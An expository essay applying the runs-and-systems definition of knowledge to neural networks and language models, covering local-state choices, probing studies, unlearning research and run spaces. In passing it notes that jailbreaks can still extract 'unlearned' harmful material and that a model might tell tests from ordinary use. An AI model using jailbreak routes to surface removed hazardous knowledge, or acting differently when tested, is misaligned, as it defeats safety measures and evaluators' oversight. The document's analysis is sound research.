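# Choosing the local state and the possible runs when saying what a neural network knows

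## What it means to say that a network knows something

The runs-and-systems account of knowledge defines mathematically what it means for one part of a system to know a fact. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s for distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. Engineers in that field already said that once the sender of a packet receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. The account makes such remarks precise. An agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible situation in which the agent would be in its current state. The agent can be anything that has a state, such as a person, a processor or a neural network.

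A neural network is a function built from many simple numerical operations, whose constants come from training instead of a programmer. People often make claims about what networks know, and the definition of knowledge offers a way to check them. But applying it requires deciding what counts as the network's state and which situations count as possible, and neither choice is obvious for a network.

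### The definition

The account is named after the run, a complete possible history of the system and its surroundings. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) describes a run as a function that assigns a global state to every moment. The global state consists of the state of each agent and the state of the environment, which covers everything else, such as messages still in transit. A point is one run at one moment, and the run space is the set of all runs that count as possible. A ground fact is a fact about the system or the world that does not mention anyone's knowledge, for instance that a register holds the value 0.

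The agent's local state consists of the variables that count as belonging to the agent, with their values at a point. The agent's view is the function that returns this local state at each point. Moses leaves the view's details to the application, with the rule of thumb that the local state should contain the information the agent may use when deciding how to act. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, also require that the view depend only on the agent's own history, so it may omit some of what has happened to the agent but cannot include anything the agent never encountered.

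Two points are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state is the same at both. Write R for the run space, (r, m) for the point at moment m of run r, and v for the view. Then:

The agent knows a fact at (r, m) if and only if the fact holds at every point (r′, m′) of R where v(r′, m′) = v(r, m).

One point where the agent has the same local state but the fact is false is enough to refute a claim that the agent knows the fact, but establishing the claim requires the whole run space, including runs that never take place. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification (2026)*, on monitoring programs while they execute, apply this definition to a system that sets a hidden bit. Agent a receives the same signal whatever the bit is, while agent b receives a signal only if the bit is 1. So b learns the bit and a does not, although a knows that b knows it.

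### A network with two inputs

One example is a network that reads two bits about a message, its topic t and its sender s. It computes one number, h = 2t + 0.01s, and outputs 1 if h is above 1 and 0 otherwise. Any combination of the two bits can occur, so the run space has four runs. Each run has two moments. At the first, the network has not yet read its input, and h and the output are blank. At the second, it has computed them.

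| Topic t | Sender s | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.01 | 1 |

If the local state is h and the input is (1,0), then after the computation h equals 2, which it does at no other point in the run space. The network can therefore distinguish this point from every other, so it knows every fact that holds there, including that t is 1 and s is 0. Each of the four inputs gives a different value of h, so with h as its local state the network knows both bits whatever the input.

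If the local state is only the output, the network knows the topic but nothing about the sender. The output is 1 on inputs (1,0) and (1,1). The topic is 1 on both, so the network knows that t is 1. The sender is 0 on one and 1 on the other, so the network does not know the sender. Likewise, the output is 0 on both (0,0) and (0,1), so the network knows that t is 0 but not the sender.

The answer to "does the network know this fact at this point?" has changed for the sender, although the network is the same. The view that returns h distinguishes more points than the view that returns the output. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, explain in general terms what the last step of such a network does. When a function sends different inputs to the same output, the output carries only the information that one of those inputs occurred. They call this "a form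 of forgetting". Here h = 2 carries "topic 1 and sender 0", and h = 2.01 carries "topic 1 and sender 1". An output of 1 carries the disjunction of the two, which amounts to "topic 1".

Knowledge in this sense obeys a set of laws that logicians call S5. Whatever an agent knows is true. It knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and every fact that holds throughout the run space. If it knows a fact, it knows that it knows it, and if it does not know a fact, it knows that it does not. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) prove these laws in the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* and show what each one depends on. The laws about logical consequences and about facts that hold everywhere follow from any definition that works by checking a set of possible situations. The others depend on properties of the relation "has the same local state as" between points. Every point has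 the same local state as itself, so an agent can know only truths. The relation is transitive, so an agent that knows a fact knows that it does. Because the relation is also symmetric, an agent that does not know a fact knows that it does not.

The small network shows why the last law holds, though it may sound extravagant. Suppose the local state is the output and the input is (1,0). The output is 1 only at this point and at (1,1), and the network does not know the sender at either. So "the network does not know the sender" holds at every point it cannot distinguish from the present one, which means the network knows that it does not know the sender. Philosophers have attacked these laws as a description of human knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, grant the objections but reply that the laws are uncontroversial for a notion that concerns only the information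 a state carries.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

The definition does not refer to thinking, and Moses describes it as "completely external". His example is a bed lamp. A switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is not lit. If any run in the run space contains a burnt-out bulb or a faulty cord, a switch in the ON position does not know that the lamp is lit. Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe knowledge to the wires of a computer. Halpern and Moses point out that even an agent whose view returns the same value at every point knows every fact that is true at all points. In the small network, the coefficient of the sender bit is 0.01 in all four runs, so the network knows this under any view, even one that leaves out h and the output.

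An agent does not have to compute what it knows. Fagin and colleagues discuss a child with mud on her forehead who has seen and heard enough to conclude that she is muddy, but is not bright enough to draw the conclusion. By the definition, she still knows that she is muddy. Similarly, suppose that each run begins by choosing two primes and storing their product in a register. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so by the definition the register knows both factors, even if no computer could find them in a lifetime. Halpern and Moses accept that this limits the use of their definition. When knowledge has to correspond closely to what a processor can do, they think it is often crucial to include the processor's computing power in the definition.

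An agent may be unable to report what it knows. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi state that a process cannot answer questions on the basis of this kind of knowledge, and that the notion is a tool for the designer who reasons about the system. In the small network, with h as the local state, the network knows the sender but has no output that could indicate it. Anyone who expects a network that "knows" something to give the right answer when asked is using a different notion of knowledge.

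Before this, the usual notion in artificial intelligence, as Rosenschein (1985) described it in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, was that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or if rules of logic allow one to derive such a sentence from others that the state encodes. A program with a database of facts about the world fits this description well. Rosenschein proposed instead what he called the situated-automata approach, which analyses knowledge through the relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, then defined knowledge as a correlation between these two states. They showed that knowledge in this sense can satisfy the S5 laws without the machine storing any formulas, and used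 the definition to analyse digital circuits from single gates upwards. In Kaelbling and Rosenschein's later version, a variable in a machine carries the information that p if p is true in every state of the world in which the variable has its present value, which is the definition over runs in different vocabulary.

The stored-sentence and correlational approaches can disagree about what a machine knows. Under the stored-sentence approach, a machine whose database contains a false sentence "knows" something untrue, unless one adds a separate requirement of truth. A state may also carry information that no sentence in the machine expresses. The number 2.01 in the small network is enough to identify who sent the message, but it is not a sentence in any language that anyone has specified. Trained networks ordinarily lack such a language too, so to apply the stored-sentence approach to one, somebody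 would first have to say which of its numbers are sentences and what they mean. The correlational approach can start from the numbers as they are.

A machine can retrieve and use a sentence it has stored, which is an advantage over the correlational definition, under which it may be unable to retrieve or use what it knows. Halpern and Moses consider it sensible, for some applications, to define knowledge as presence in a designated part of storage. They write that there is "no unique 'correct' answer" to the question of what it means for a processor to know a fact.

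### What a language model has that could count as its state

The small network has two obvious candidates for its local state, and a language model has more. A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token after another. The moments of a run are then most naturally the steps at which it adds a token.

A model's weights are the constants that training has set, usually billions of them, and they stay the same while the model answers. Its context is the text it is currently working from. *Context windows*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, defines this as all the text the model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself, and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Users and the surrounding software supply most of the context,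 and the model adds to it as it writes.

Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from the context to the next token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding (2026)* gives the standard description of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the current ones. Each layer also derives a "key" and a "value" from every token, which the model uses to process later tokens. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model does not recompute them at every step. The model computes the cache from the context and the weights, but the cache is distinct from both. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference (2026)* also distinguishes it from prompt caching, in which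 a service reuses stored results from one request for a later one with a matching prompt.

The sampled tokens come last. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the next token is usually drawn at random according to those probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention (2026)* describes generation as a process whose state is the cache and whose actions are the sampled tokens. The current cache and the sampled token determine the next cache. On this description, two runs that start from the same weights and prompt can diverge only when a token is sampled.

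These candidates overlap a good deal, but they do not always carry the same information. When a long conversation nears the context limit, Anthropic's app asks the model for a summary, which then replaces the conversation. If two different conversations yielded the same summary and were followed by the same next message, the model would have identical contexts. With the context as local state, it could no longer know which conversation had taken place. *Thinking Outside the Box (2026)* explains that in some systems the cache may keep traces of tokens that have dropped out of the window, so it can hold information that the context lacks.

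Suppose a model's context stores the sentence "This message is from Alice". On the runs account, with the context as local state, the model knows that its context contains those words. It knows that Alice sent the message only if she did so in every possible run with exactly the same context, so it doesn't know this if an impostor sent the message in even one such run. On the older approach, one might say that the model knows who sent the message because the sentence is stored in its context.

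Whether a real network counts as knowing something therefore depends on three choices: which variables make up the local state, which runs belong to the run space, and when two values of the local state count as the same. In the small network, only the choice of variables was explicit. The other two were unstated assumptions that all four inputs can occur and that two values of h are the same only if they are exactly equal.

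## Choosing which variables belong to the network's state

Halpern and Moses place an agent's possible views between two extremes. At one extreme, the view returns the same value at every point, so the agent knows only the facts that hold throughout the run space. At the other, the view returns the agent's complete history, which consists of its initial state and every message it has sent or received so far, in order, with clock readings if it has a clock. No view distinguishes more points than this one, because a view may depend only on the agent's own history.

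Between these extremes, a view could return the agent's current internal state, the contents of its memory, or only the position of its program counter, which marks the instruction a program has reached. An agent whose view is its current state can forget, because if two histories lead to the same state, it no longer knows which one took place. An agent whose view is its complete history keeps a record of what it once knew. At four o'clock it does not know that it is three o'clock, because that is false, but it knows that it knew this an hour ago.

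### What a finer view adds

One view is finer than another if any two points with the same value under the first also have the same value under the second. In the small network, the view that returns h is finer than the view that returns the output, because the network computes its output from h.

An agent that knows a ground fact under one view also knows it under any finer view. Suppose v is finer than w, and under w the agent knows the ground fact P at a point x. Then P holds at every point y where w(y) = w(x). Since v is finer, every point y where v(y) = v(x) also has w(y) = w(x), so P holds at all of these points. The agent therefore knows P at x under v.

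A finer view leaves the agent with the same points to check or fewer, which cannot produce a new counterexample.

The proof needs P to be a ground fact, because the truth of other facts can change with the view. For example, if the network's local state is its output, it knows at (1,0) that it does not know the sender. If its local state is h, it does know the sender there, so it cannot know that it doesn't, because only true facts can be known.

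Some conclusions about what a network knows do not depend on the choice of local state. If the network knows a ground fact under one local state, it knows it under every finer one. If it does not know the fact even with its complete history, it does not know it under any local state. Halpern and Moses therefore often use the complete history to prove that a task is impossible, since agents that cannot perform an action with that much knowledge generally cannot perform it at all. The choice matters only when the network knows the fact under a finer state but not under a coarser one.

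Two views can be incomparable, meaning that neither is finer than the other. In the small network, the second decimal digit of h is 0, 1, 0 and 1 on the four inputs. A view that returns this digit therefore gives knowledge of the sender but not the topic, while the output gives knowledge of the topic but not the sender.

### From the sampled token to the memory files

The narrowest candidate for a language model's local state is the token it has just sampled. With this choice, a model that has just produced "Paris" knows only what is true at every point where it produces "Paris". Those points include answers about France, sentences in novels and lists of hotels, so the model knows very little, and it forgets that when it samples the next token.

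Researchers who study what a model represents often look at its activations at one layer and one position in the text. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe the last steps of generation as a chain. The model computes a final vector of activations from the context, turns that vector into a score for each possible token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token. The final vector therefore determines the probabilities but not the token, which is drawn at random. A vector from a middle layer does not determine the probabilities either, because the layers above it also use the keys and values of earlier tokens.

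The full cache, together with the newest token and the weights, determines the probabilities for the next token. If the software compresses or clears part of the cache, two caches that differed may become identical, and the model then loses the information that distinguished them.

If the model computed the cache from the context alone, using the context as the state distinguishes every pair of runs that using the cache does. The two choices may distinguish the same runs if states count as the same only when they match exactly, because even one vector of activations may be different for every text.

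A model can forget when a text outgrows its context limit. Suppose a version of the small network reads a series of messages, and its context holds the topics of the last two. In one run the topics are 1, 0, 0, and in another they are 0, 0, 0. After the second message the contexts are (1,0) and (0,0), so the network knows the topic of the first message. After the third message the context is (0,0) in both runs, and the network no longer knows it. It would still know the topic if its state were its complete history, or a cache that keeps a trace of the first message, as the caches of some systems do. With such a cache, the context is not finer than the cache, because two points with the same context can have different caches.

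The weights do not fit into this order from narrow to wide. If they are the same in every run, adding them to the local state does not change what the network counts as knowing. Adding them can make a difference only if the run space includes runs in which training went differently.

The widest candidate for the state includes the memory files and tools around the model. Halpern and Moses define a group's joint view as the collection of its members' views. The group can tell two points apart if at least one member can. What the group knows under this view is called distributed knowledge, and it can include facts that no member knows. Suppose the context records a customer's order number as 4417, and a database records that order 4417 left the warehouse on Tuesday. If both records are correct in every run, the model and the database together know when the customer's order left, though neither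 knows it alone. If the model looks up the order, the result enters the context and the model itself comes to know when the order left. Halpern and Moses call this kind of change fact discovery.

### What the agent may use when it acts

The main criterion for choosing among these candidates is Moses's rule of thumb that the state should include what the agent may use in deciding how to act. His theorem, the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, gives a reason to follow this rule.

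In the theorem, a fact is a necessary condition for an action if the fact holds at every point where the agent performs the action. An action is "conscious", which here does not imply awareness, if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. If the agent performs a conscious action at one point, it therefore also performs it at every point it cannot distinguish from that one.

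By the theorem, an agent performing a conscious action knows any fact that is a necessary condition for that action. To prove this, suppose the agent performed the action at some point x without knowing the fact. By the definition of knowledge, the fact would be false at some point y that the agent cannot distinguish from x. Because the action is conscious, the agent would also perform it at y. But the fact is a necessary condition for the action, so it must be true at y, which is a contradiction.

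Moses illustrates this with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. The machine loses its connection to the bank and refuses to pay Alice, who has enough money. Its local state is the same as it would be if her account were empty, so if it paid her, it would also pay her when her account was empty, which would break the rule. A machine that follows the rule therefore has to know that the customer has enough money, even though the rule concerns only accounts and payments.

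In the small network, the topic being 1 is a necessary condition for the output 1. If h is the local state, the output is a conscious action, so by the theorem the network knows that the topic is 1 whenever it outputs 1.

Suppose instead that the local state is only the second decimal digit of h. The digit is 0 at both (1,0) and (0,0), but the output is 1 at (1,0) and 0 at (0,0). The network then outputs 1 only when the topic is 1, yet it never knows the topic. This does not contradict the theorem, because the local state leaves out what the network acts on, so the digit does not determine the output and the action is not conscious.

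The same mistake is possible with a language model. Suppose a model answers "Alice" only when Alice wrote the message. A researcher examines one middle-layer vector, finds that it is compatible with several senders, and concludes that the model does not know who wrote the message. But the model's answer also depends on activations at other positions. If the local state included those activations and determined the answer, the model would know that Alice wrote the message whenever it answered "Alice".

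The theorem requires the local state to contain enough information to determine the action, but more than one state can meet this requirement. In the small network, the output, h and the complete history each determine the output. The rule of thumb narrows the choice by excluding information that the agent cannot use.

Whether a variable may influence the network's action, and so belongs in its local state, depends on the action considered. A file that the model has not opened has no influence on the next token, so it does not belong in the local state for that action. If the action is an hour's work, the model can open the file and act on it, so there is a case for including it.

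### Where the random draw belongs

A model that samples its tokens does not meet the theorem's condition, because the same context and activations can lead to different tokens. Moses notes that the theorem as stated does not cover such cases, although variants of it do. Halpern and Moses include an agent's random coin tosses in its complete history.

Suppose that the small network also draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 only if h is above 1 and u is below 0.9. If we distinguish values of u only by whether they are below 0.9, there are now eight runs. On the input (1,0), h is 2 in both runs, but the output is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so h no longer determines the output.

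The network still knows the topic when it outputs 1, because the topic is 1 whenever h is 2 or 2.01. It does not know that u was below 0.9, although this is also necessary for the output to be 1. If we add u to the local state, the network knows both facts.

The network's state can leave out the random draw that selects each token without losing knowledge of other facts, as long as every possible draw can occur in every situation. Suppose a model produces a token at x, and some fact is necessary for producing it but false at an indistinguishable point y. The activations are the same at both points, so the token has the same positive probability at y. There is then a run just like the one through y except that the draw yields this token. If the fact does not concern the draw, it is also false in that run, which contradicts the assumption that it is necessary.

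For the theorem to hold for every fact, the local state should therefore include the draw at the moment when the model produces the token. Afterwards the token is in the context, which records the result of the draw. Software usually computes "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, which fixes all the numbers that follow. A model with the seed in its local state would know its later draws before making them. For sampling to count as chance, the local state should therefore include past draws but not the seed, which belongs in the environment.

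### Information that nothing uses

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, has described an example that tests the rule of thumb. A computer in a shipping container uses a camera to search for an object and records the object's location in memory. Light from the object reaches the camera and also falls on the computer's metal case. Each photon may slightly alter the surface, so in time the case carries detailed information about where the object is. If the local state is the exact microscopic state of the case, and no such state occurs with two different locations of the object, then by the runs definition the case knows where the object is.

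The rule of thumb keeps this information out of the computer's local state, because if the computer prints the location, what it prints depends on its memory and not on marks in the metal. The case performs no actions, so the rule gives no reason to put anything in its state. The definition still applies to the case, as it does to the switch of a bed lamp, but Moses expects that people will mostly ascribe knowledge to things that can act.

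The other two choices can also remove the knowledge in this case. If other light and heat disturb the metal differently from run to run, the same microscopic state may occur with different locations. If states that differ only microscopically count as the same, the marks no longer distinguish one state from another, but the record in memory still does.

The small network has a similar case. The sender changes h by only 0.01, which never moves h across the threshold of 1, so no output depends on the sender. But the output does depend on h, so the rule of thumb puts h in the local state, along with the information h carries about the sender. The rule selects whole variables, so excluding that information would require treating h = 2 and h = 2.01 as the same state.

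### Answers that a model ranks first but does not give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what language models know according to their outputs with what they know according to their activations. For each question, they graded a method of scoring answers by the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which it scored the correct one higher, rather than using the runs definition. Some methods used only token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another was a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of activations and was trained on other questions to recognise correct answers.

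The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The classifier beat every probability-based method for every model and type of question. It beat the best of those methods by 40% on average, by 57% for Google's Gemma and by 14% for Meta's Llama.

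One question for Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranked three of the pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

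The refinement proof gives reason to expect activations to do better than the probabilities, because the model computes the probabilities from them, but a simple classifier could still have failed to find the extra information. The size of the lead is more informative than its existence. However, the classifier uses activations from after the model has read both the question and a candidate answer, so its success does not establish that the activations identify the answer earlier, when the model has read only the question and has to begin its reply.

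This may help to explain why, for 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Recognising an answer and producing it happen at different points, and a model can have different knowledge at each. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. By the rule of thumb, the information the classifier finds belongs in the local state of the model and classifier together, since that system acts on it. It is less clear whether the information belongs in the state of the model alone.

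*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) disputes how much the activations add. It tested models on judging whether answers were valid, using exact labels. With no classifier, the difference between a model's scores for YES and NO ranked valid answers above invalid ones with a grade between 0.887 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect. A classifier on activations raised the grade by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' actual YES or NO answers were much worse than their scores because the cut-off between YES and NO was in the wrong place, and adjusting that one number fixed the problem. Most of the "hidden" knowledge was therefore already in the output scores, and it counts as hidden only if the local state is just the final token.

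A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the lead that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their grade depends only on the order of the scores. But the lead could come partly from the form of the answers. In ordinary question answering, the same paper found that ten surface features of the answers did as well as classifiers on activations, or better, when applied to new data. Any success that comes from the form of an answer is not evidence that the model knows the fact.

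A model's behaviour can also be evidence about its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a model as encoding a fact if at least one introductory text leads it to reproduce the fact. It counts the model as knowing the fact only if the model recalls it however the question is phrased, and in both directions, so a single failure rules out knowledge. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the leading models are limited by recall rather than encoding.

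*On the Tip of the Tongue* gives a model the first token of the correct answer and has it produce the rest. Because the first token narrows down the answer, the test also uses wrong first tokens that are equally likely and belong to the same type of answer. If a model fails without the hint and succeeds with it, the success is evidence of what the weights store. But the hint changes the context, so the model still did not know the answer with the original context as its local state.

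### Facts that remain in the weights after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, for instance about weapons, without training a new model from scratch. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) examines whether the methods of the time removed facts or only made them harder to reach. By its definition, a fact is gone if the weights would not be predictably different had the fact been different. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero, which means that seeing the weights does not help in guessing the answer.

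This claim takes the weights as the local state, and its run space includes runs where the answer is different. It also requires more than an absence of knowledge. If the weights make 1948 more likely but do not rule out 1949, the network does not know the date by the runs definition, but the weights still carry some information about it.

Deeb and Roger could not compute this quantity, so they used a test. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, ran unlearning on all of them, retrained the model on four fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining did not teach the remaining facts, so any recovery had to come from what the weights still held. For facts from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Facts from a later round of training were easier to remove,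 and two of the three unlearning methods kept their recovery below 35%.

One of the methods, RMU, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material. Linear classifiers find little in these activations, but people can still extract the information with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Judging by the classifiers and its answers to ordinary questions, the model seems to have forgotten the material, but its weights still hold the facts.

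Under the rule of thumb, whether the weights belong in the local state depends on what people can do with the model. If the company that runs it allows only ordinary questions, and nobody finds a jailbreak, the remaining facts don't affect anything the model does. If people can download the weights and retrain them, the facts may affect the model's later actions, which is a reason to put the weights in the local state.

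Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how activations can contain information that the outputs don't reveal. Suppose the final activations are two numbers, a and b, and the scores for the tokens "yes" and "no" are a + b and b. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is a. Changing b changes the activations but not the probabilities, so nobody can learn b from the output, however often they sample it.

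Their theorem covers the general case. It concerns one direction in activation space, such as that of b above, and the average position μ along it for each sensitive content. Let ε measure how unevenly the scores respond to movement in that direction. If the rest of the variation in the activations is independent of the content and the context, and the noise along the direction is Gaussian with variance τ², then the next token contains at most ε² Var(μ) of information about the content, given the context. The activations contain at least ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²), where N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread. Because this second bound does not depend on ε, unlearning can reduce ε to zero, which removes all the information from the output, without removing any from the activations.

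To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer to turn that layer's activations into text. They used 80% of the questions about the unlearned material for training and the other 20% for testing. Several unlearned models scored almost zero when asked to continue news articles they should have forgotten, but decoders on their middle layers recovered substantial parts of the articles. One model gave 2004 as the year of an event in an unlearned article, but a decoder on its 28th layer gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had done well against linear classifiers but did badly against these decoders, so the verdict depends on how a variable is read as well as which variable is chosen.

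The decoders might have learned some of this themselves. In one experiment, the unlearned material was 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so the training questions may have contained information about the authors in the test questions. Deeb and Roger chose independent facts to avoid this problem.

Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to defeat the decoders as well as give clean outputs. On the news articles, this unlearning lowered the score for verbatim recall from 56.3 to 0.9. After brief retraining on a small part of the forgotten text, the score rose to 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier method. Some of the rise may be ordinary learning, because the test material included the retraining text.

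Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to newer unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They found that earlier methods mostly change the directions in which the model's activations vary most, and that retraining quickly reverses those changes. Their own method works on the directions in which activations vary little. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, biology and the years of historical events. In the table, the new method is the combination of techniques that had the lowest accuracy after retraining.

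| Questions | Before unlearning | RMU | RMU, after retraining | New method | New method, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so little seems to be left for this amount of retraining to recover. The 2024 finding therefore does not hold for every method. But this does not prove that the weights no longer carry the facts. Xiao and colleagues estimate that retraining undoes a share of about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of a change, where c is a constant, σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and T is the number of retraining steps. A small variance slows recovery, but the formula still approaches full recovery as T grows. They argue separately that even unlimited retraining could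 not reliably rebuild these directions, because its effects on them average out. Deeb and Roger had already warned that a model may pass their test with the facts still in its weights, for instance if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the network.

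## Choosing which runs are possible

To decide whether unlearning has removed a fact, Deeb and Roger have to consider runs that never took place, in which the World Health Organization began in a different year. Any verdict on what a network knows depends on which of these hypothetical runs we count as possible, so two people who agree on the local state can still reach opposite verdicts.

Nobody can list the runs of a realistic system one at a time, so the usual method is to state a few conditions that generate the runs.

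### How a setting generates a run space

In *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, Halpern describes a setting as having four parts. The first is a set of initial global states. The second is a protocol for the environment, which specifies what the environment may do in each state, such as lose a message or deliver it within five rounds. The third is a transition function, which gives the global state that results when the agents and the environment act. The fourth is an admissibility condition, which excludes some runs based on their entire course. For example, it can require that a message eventually arrives if an agent keeps sending it forever. No single step of a run can violate that requirement, so the other three parts cannot express it.

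The agent also has a program, which determines what it may do in each local state. A run belongs to the run space if it starts in an initial state, every later state results from actions that the programs allow, and the run is admissible. For the small network, the initial states are the four pairs of bits. The environment does nothing after supplying the input, the network's program computes h and the output in one step, and every run is admissible. These choices generate exactly the four runs in the earlier table.

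In one of Halpern's examples, an agent's local state is a number y, and the environment contains a number x that the agent cannot observe. The agent never knows whether x is 0 if x can start at any value, but it always knows that x is 0 if the only initial state has x = 0.

Because the agent's program helps to generate the runs, the agent also knows whatever its program guarantees. A sender whose program always sends a message in the second round knows beforehand that it will. To reason about what would happen if an agent departed from its program, Halpern and Moses's *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (2018) adds runs that the program does not generate. With these runs included, the agents no longer know that anyone is following the program. The paper therefore ranks the runs by likelihood and defines an agent's beliefs by the most likely runs that fit its local state.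 As long as the agents follow the program, these beliefs match what they knew before the runs were added.

A language model's knowledge about itself depends just as much on which runs count as possible. If every possible run uses the same weights, the model knows every regularity in its own behaviour. If runs with other weights are also possible, it loses this knowledge unless its local state includes the weights.

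When a program contains tests for knowledge, such as "if you know that x is 0, add 1 to y", the method becomes circular, because the test results depend on the run space and the run space depends on what the program does. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) discusses an agent that cannot observe a variable x, which starts at 0. The agent may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and may set x to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. Suppose x reaches 3 in some run but does not reach 1 in any run. Then the agent always knows that x is not 1, so it may set x to 3, but it never knows that x is not 3, so it may not set x to 1. This run space is consistent, but so is the one where x reaches 1 and never 3, and nothing in the example determines which to choose.

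This problem doesn't arise for a trained network, because the network computes its next step from the numbers in its local state. So a setting and a set of weights generate one run space.

### Memory, chance and the environment

In their 1986 paper, Fagin and colleagues examined how assumptions about a system limit what its agents can know. Suppose Alice does not know whether p, a fact about the environment, is true. But she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it is true, and that if p is false, Bob does not know it is false. The S5 laws permit this combination, but an apparently sound argument rules it out.

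If p were false, neither Alice nor Bob would know it. Bob could then truthfully tell Alice that he does not know p, and she would conclude that p is false. They would have discovered a fact about the environment just by talking, although neither had any information about it. That is impossible, so p must be true. The same reasoning applies at every point that Alice cannot distinguish from the present one, so she knows p, contrary to the assumption.

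Let p be the fact that the communication line between them works. Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so Bob knows p. Alice does not know whether her message arrived, but she knows that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell whether it is down or she sent nothing. The argument ruled out this combination.

The argument assumed that the environment does not affect what happens after a run starts, but a broken line does. It also assumed that agents never forget, and that each agent starts with only its own separate observation of the environment. When all three assumptions hold, knowledge obeys laws beyond those of S5. If any one fails, every combination that S5 permits can occur.

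Language models often violate the first two. A model forgets when a summary replaces the conversation. If it uses a search tool, a broken connection changes what happens next, and the model can learn something about the connection from the lack of a reply. Modeling a conversation as a plain exchange of messages may therefore rule out states of knowledge that the real system can reach.

The choice of possible runs also depends on whether the system is deterministic, meaning that its initial state fixes the whole run. Fagin and colleagues note that this can depend on the level of description, since a system of deterministic parts may look random if the description leaves some of them out. In a language model, the seed is such a part. Suppose that the small network draws the random number u, as in the previous section, and that its local state is the input. If u has the same value in every possible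 run, the network knows its output before computing it. If u can take any value between 0 and 1, the network does not know in advance that it will output 1 on the input (1,0), because it outputs 0 whenever u is 0.9 or more.

### Six run spaces for a language model

For a fixed model, the widest choice of possible runs allows every string of tokens as context in any state of the world. This avoids having to justify leaving a run out. But if the local state is the context, the model then knows hardly any changeable facts about the world outside its text. For example, "This message is from Alice" can appear in the context whoever wrote the message.

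A narrower run space contains only text like the text the model was trained on. This seems natural, because the model learned its regularities from such text. But if "like" refers to a probability distribution that gives every string some chance, however small, then every string is still possible. Excluding any strings requires a cut-off, which the training text does not supply. The training text also contains many false sentences.

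Deployment traffic is what people and software send to the model, and it is the obvious choice for anyone who cares about the consequences of using the model. It includes strange requests and deliberate attacks, and it changes over time. A company can sample past traffic, but it cannot list in advance all the inputs the model will receive.

A test set is the only one of these that a researcher can go through completely, but it may contain accidental regularities. If every message from a certain sender in the test set happens to concern the same topic, a model that recognises the topic counts as knowing the sender. Another complication arises if the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

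Varying the seed while holding the prompt fixed also adds runs in which the model samples different tokens. Small numerical differences between repeated computations can have a similar effect. These runs matter mainly for facts about what the model will do.

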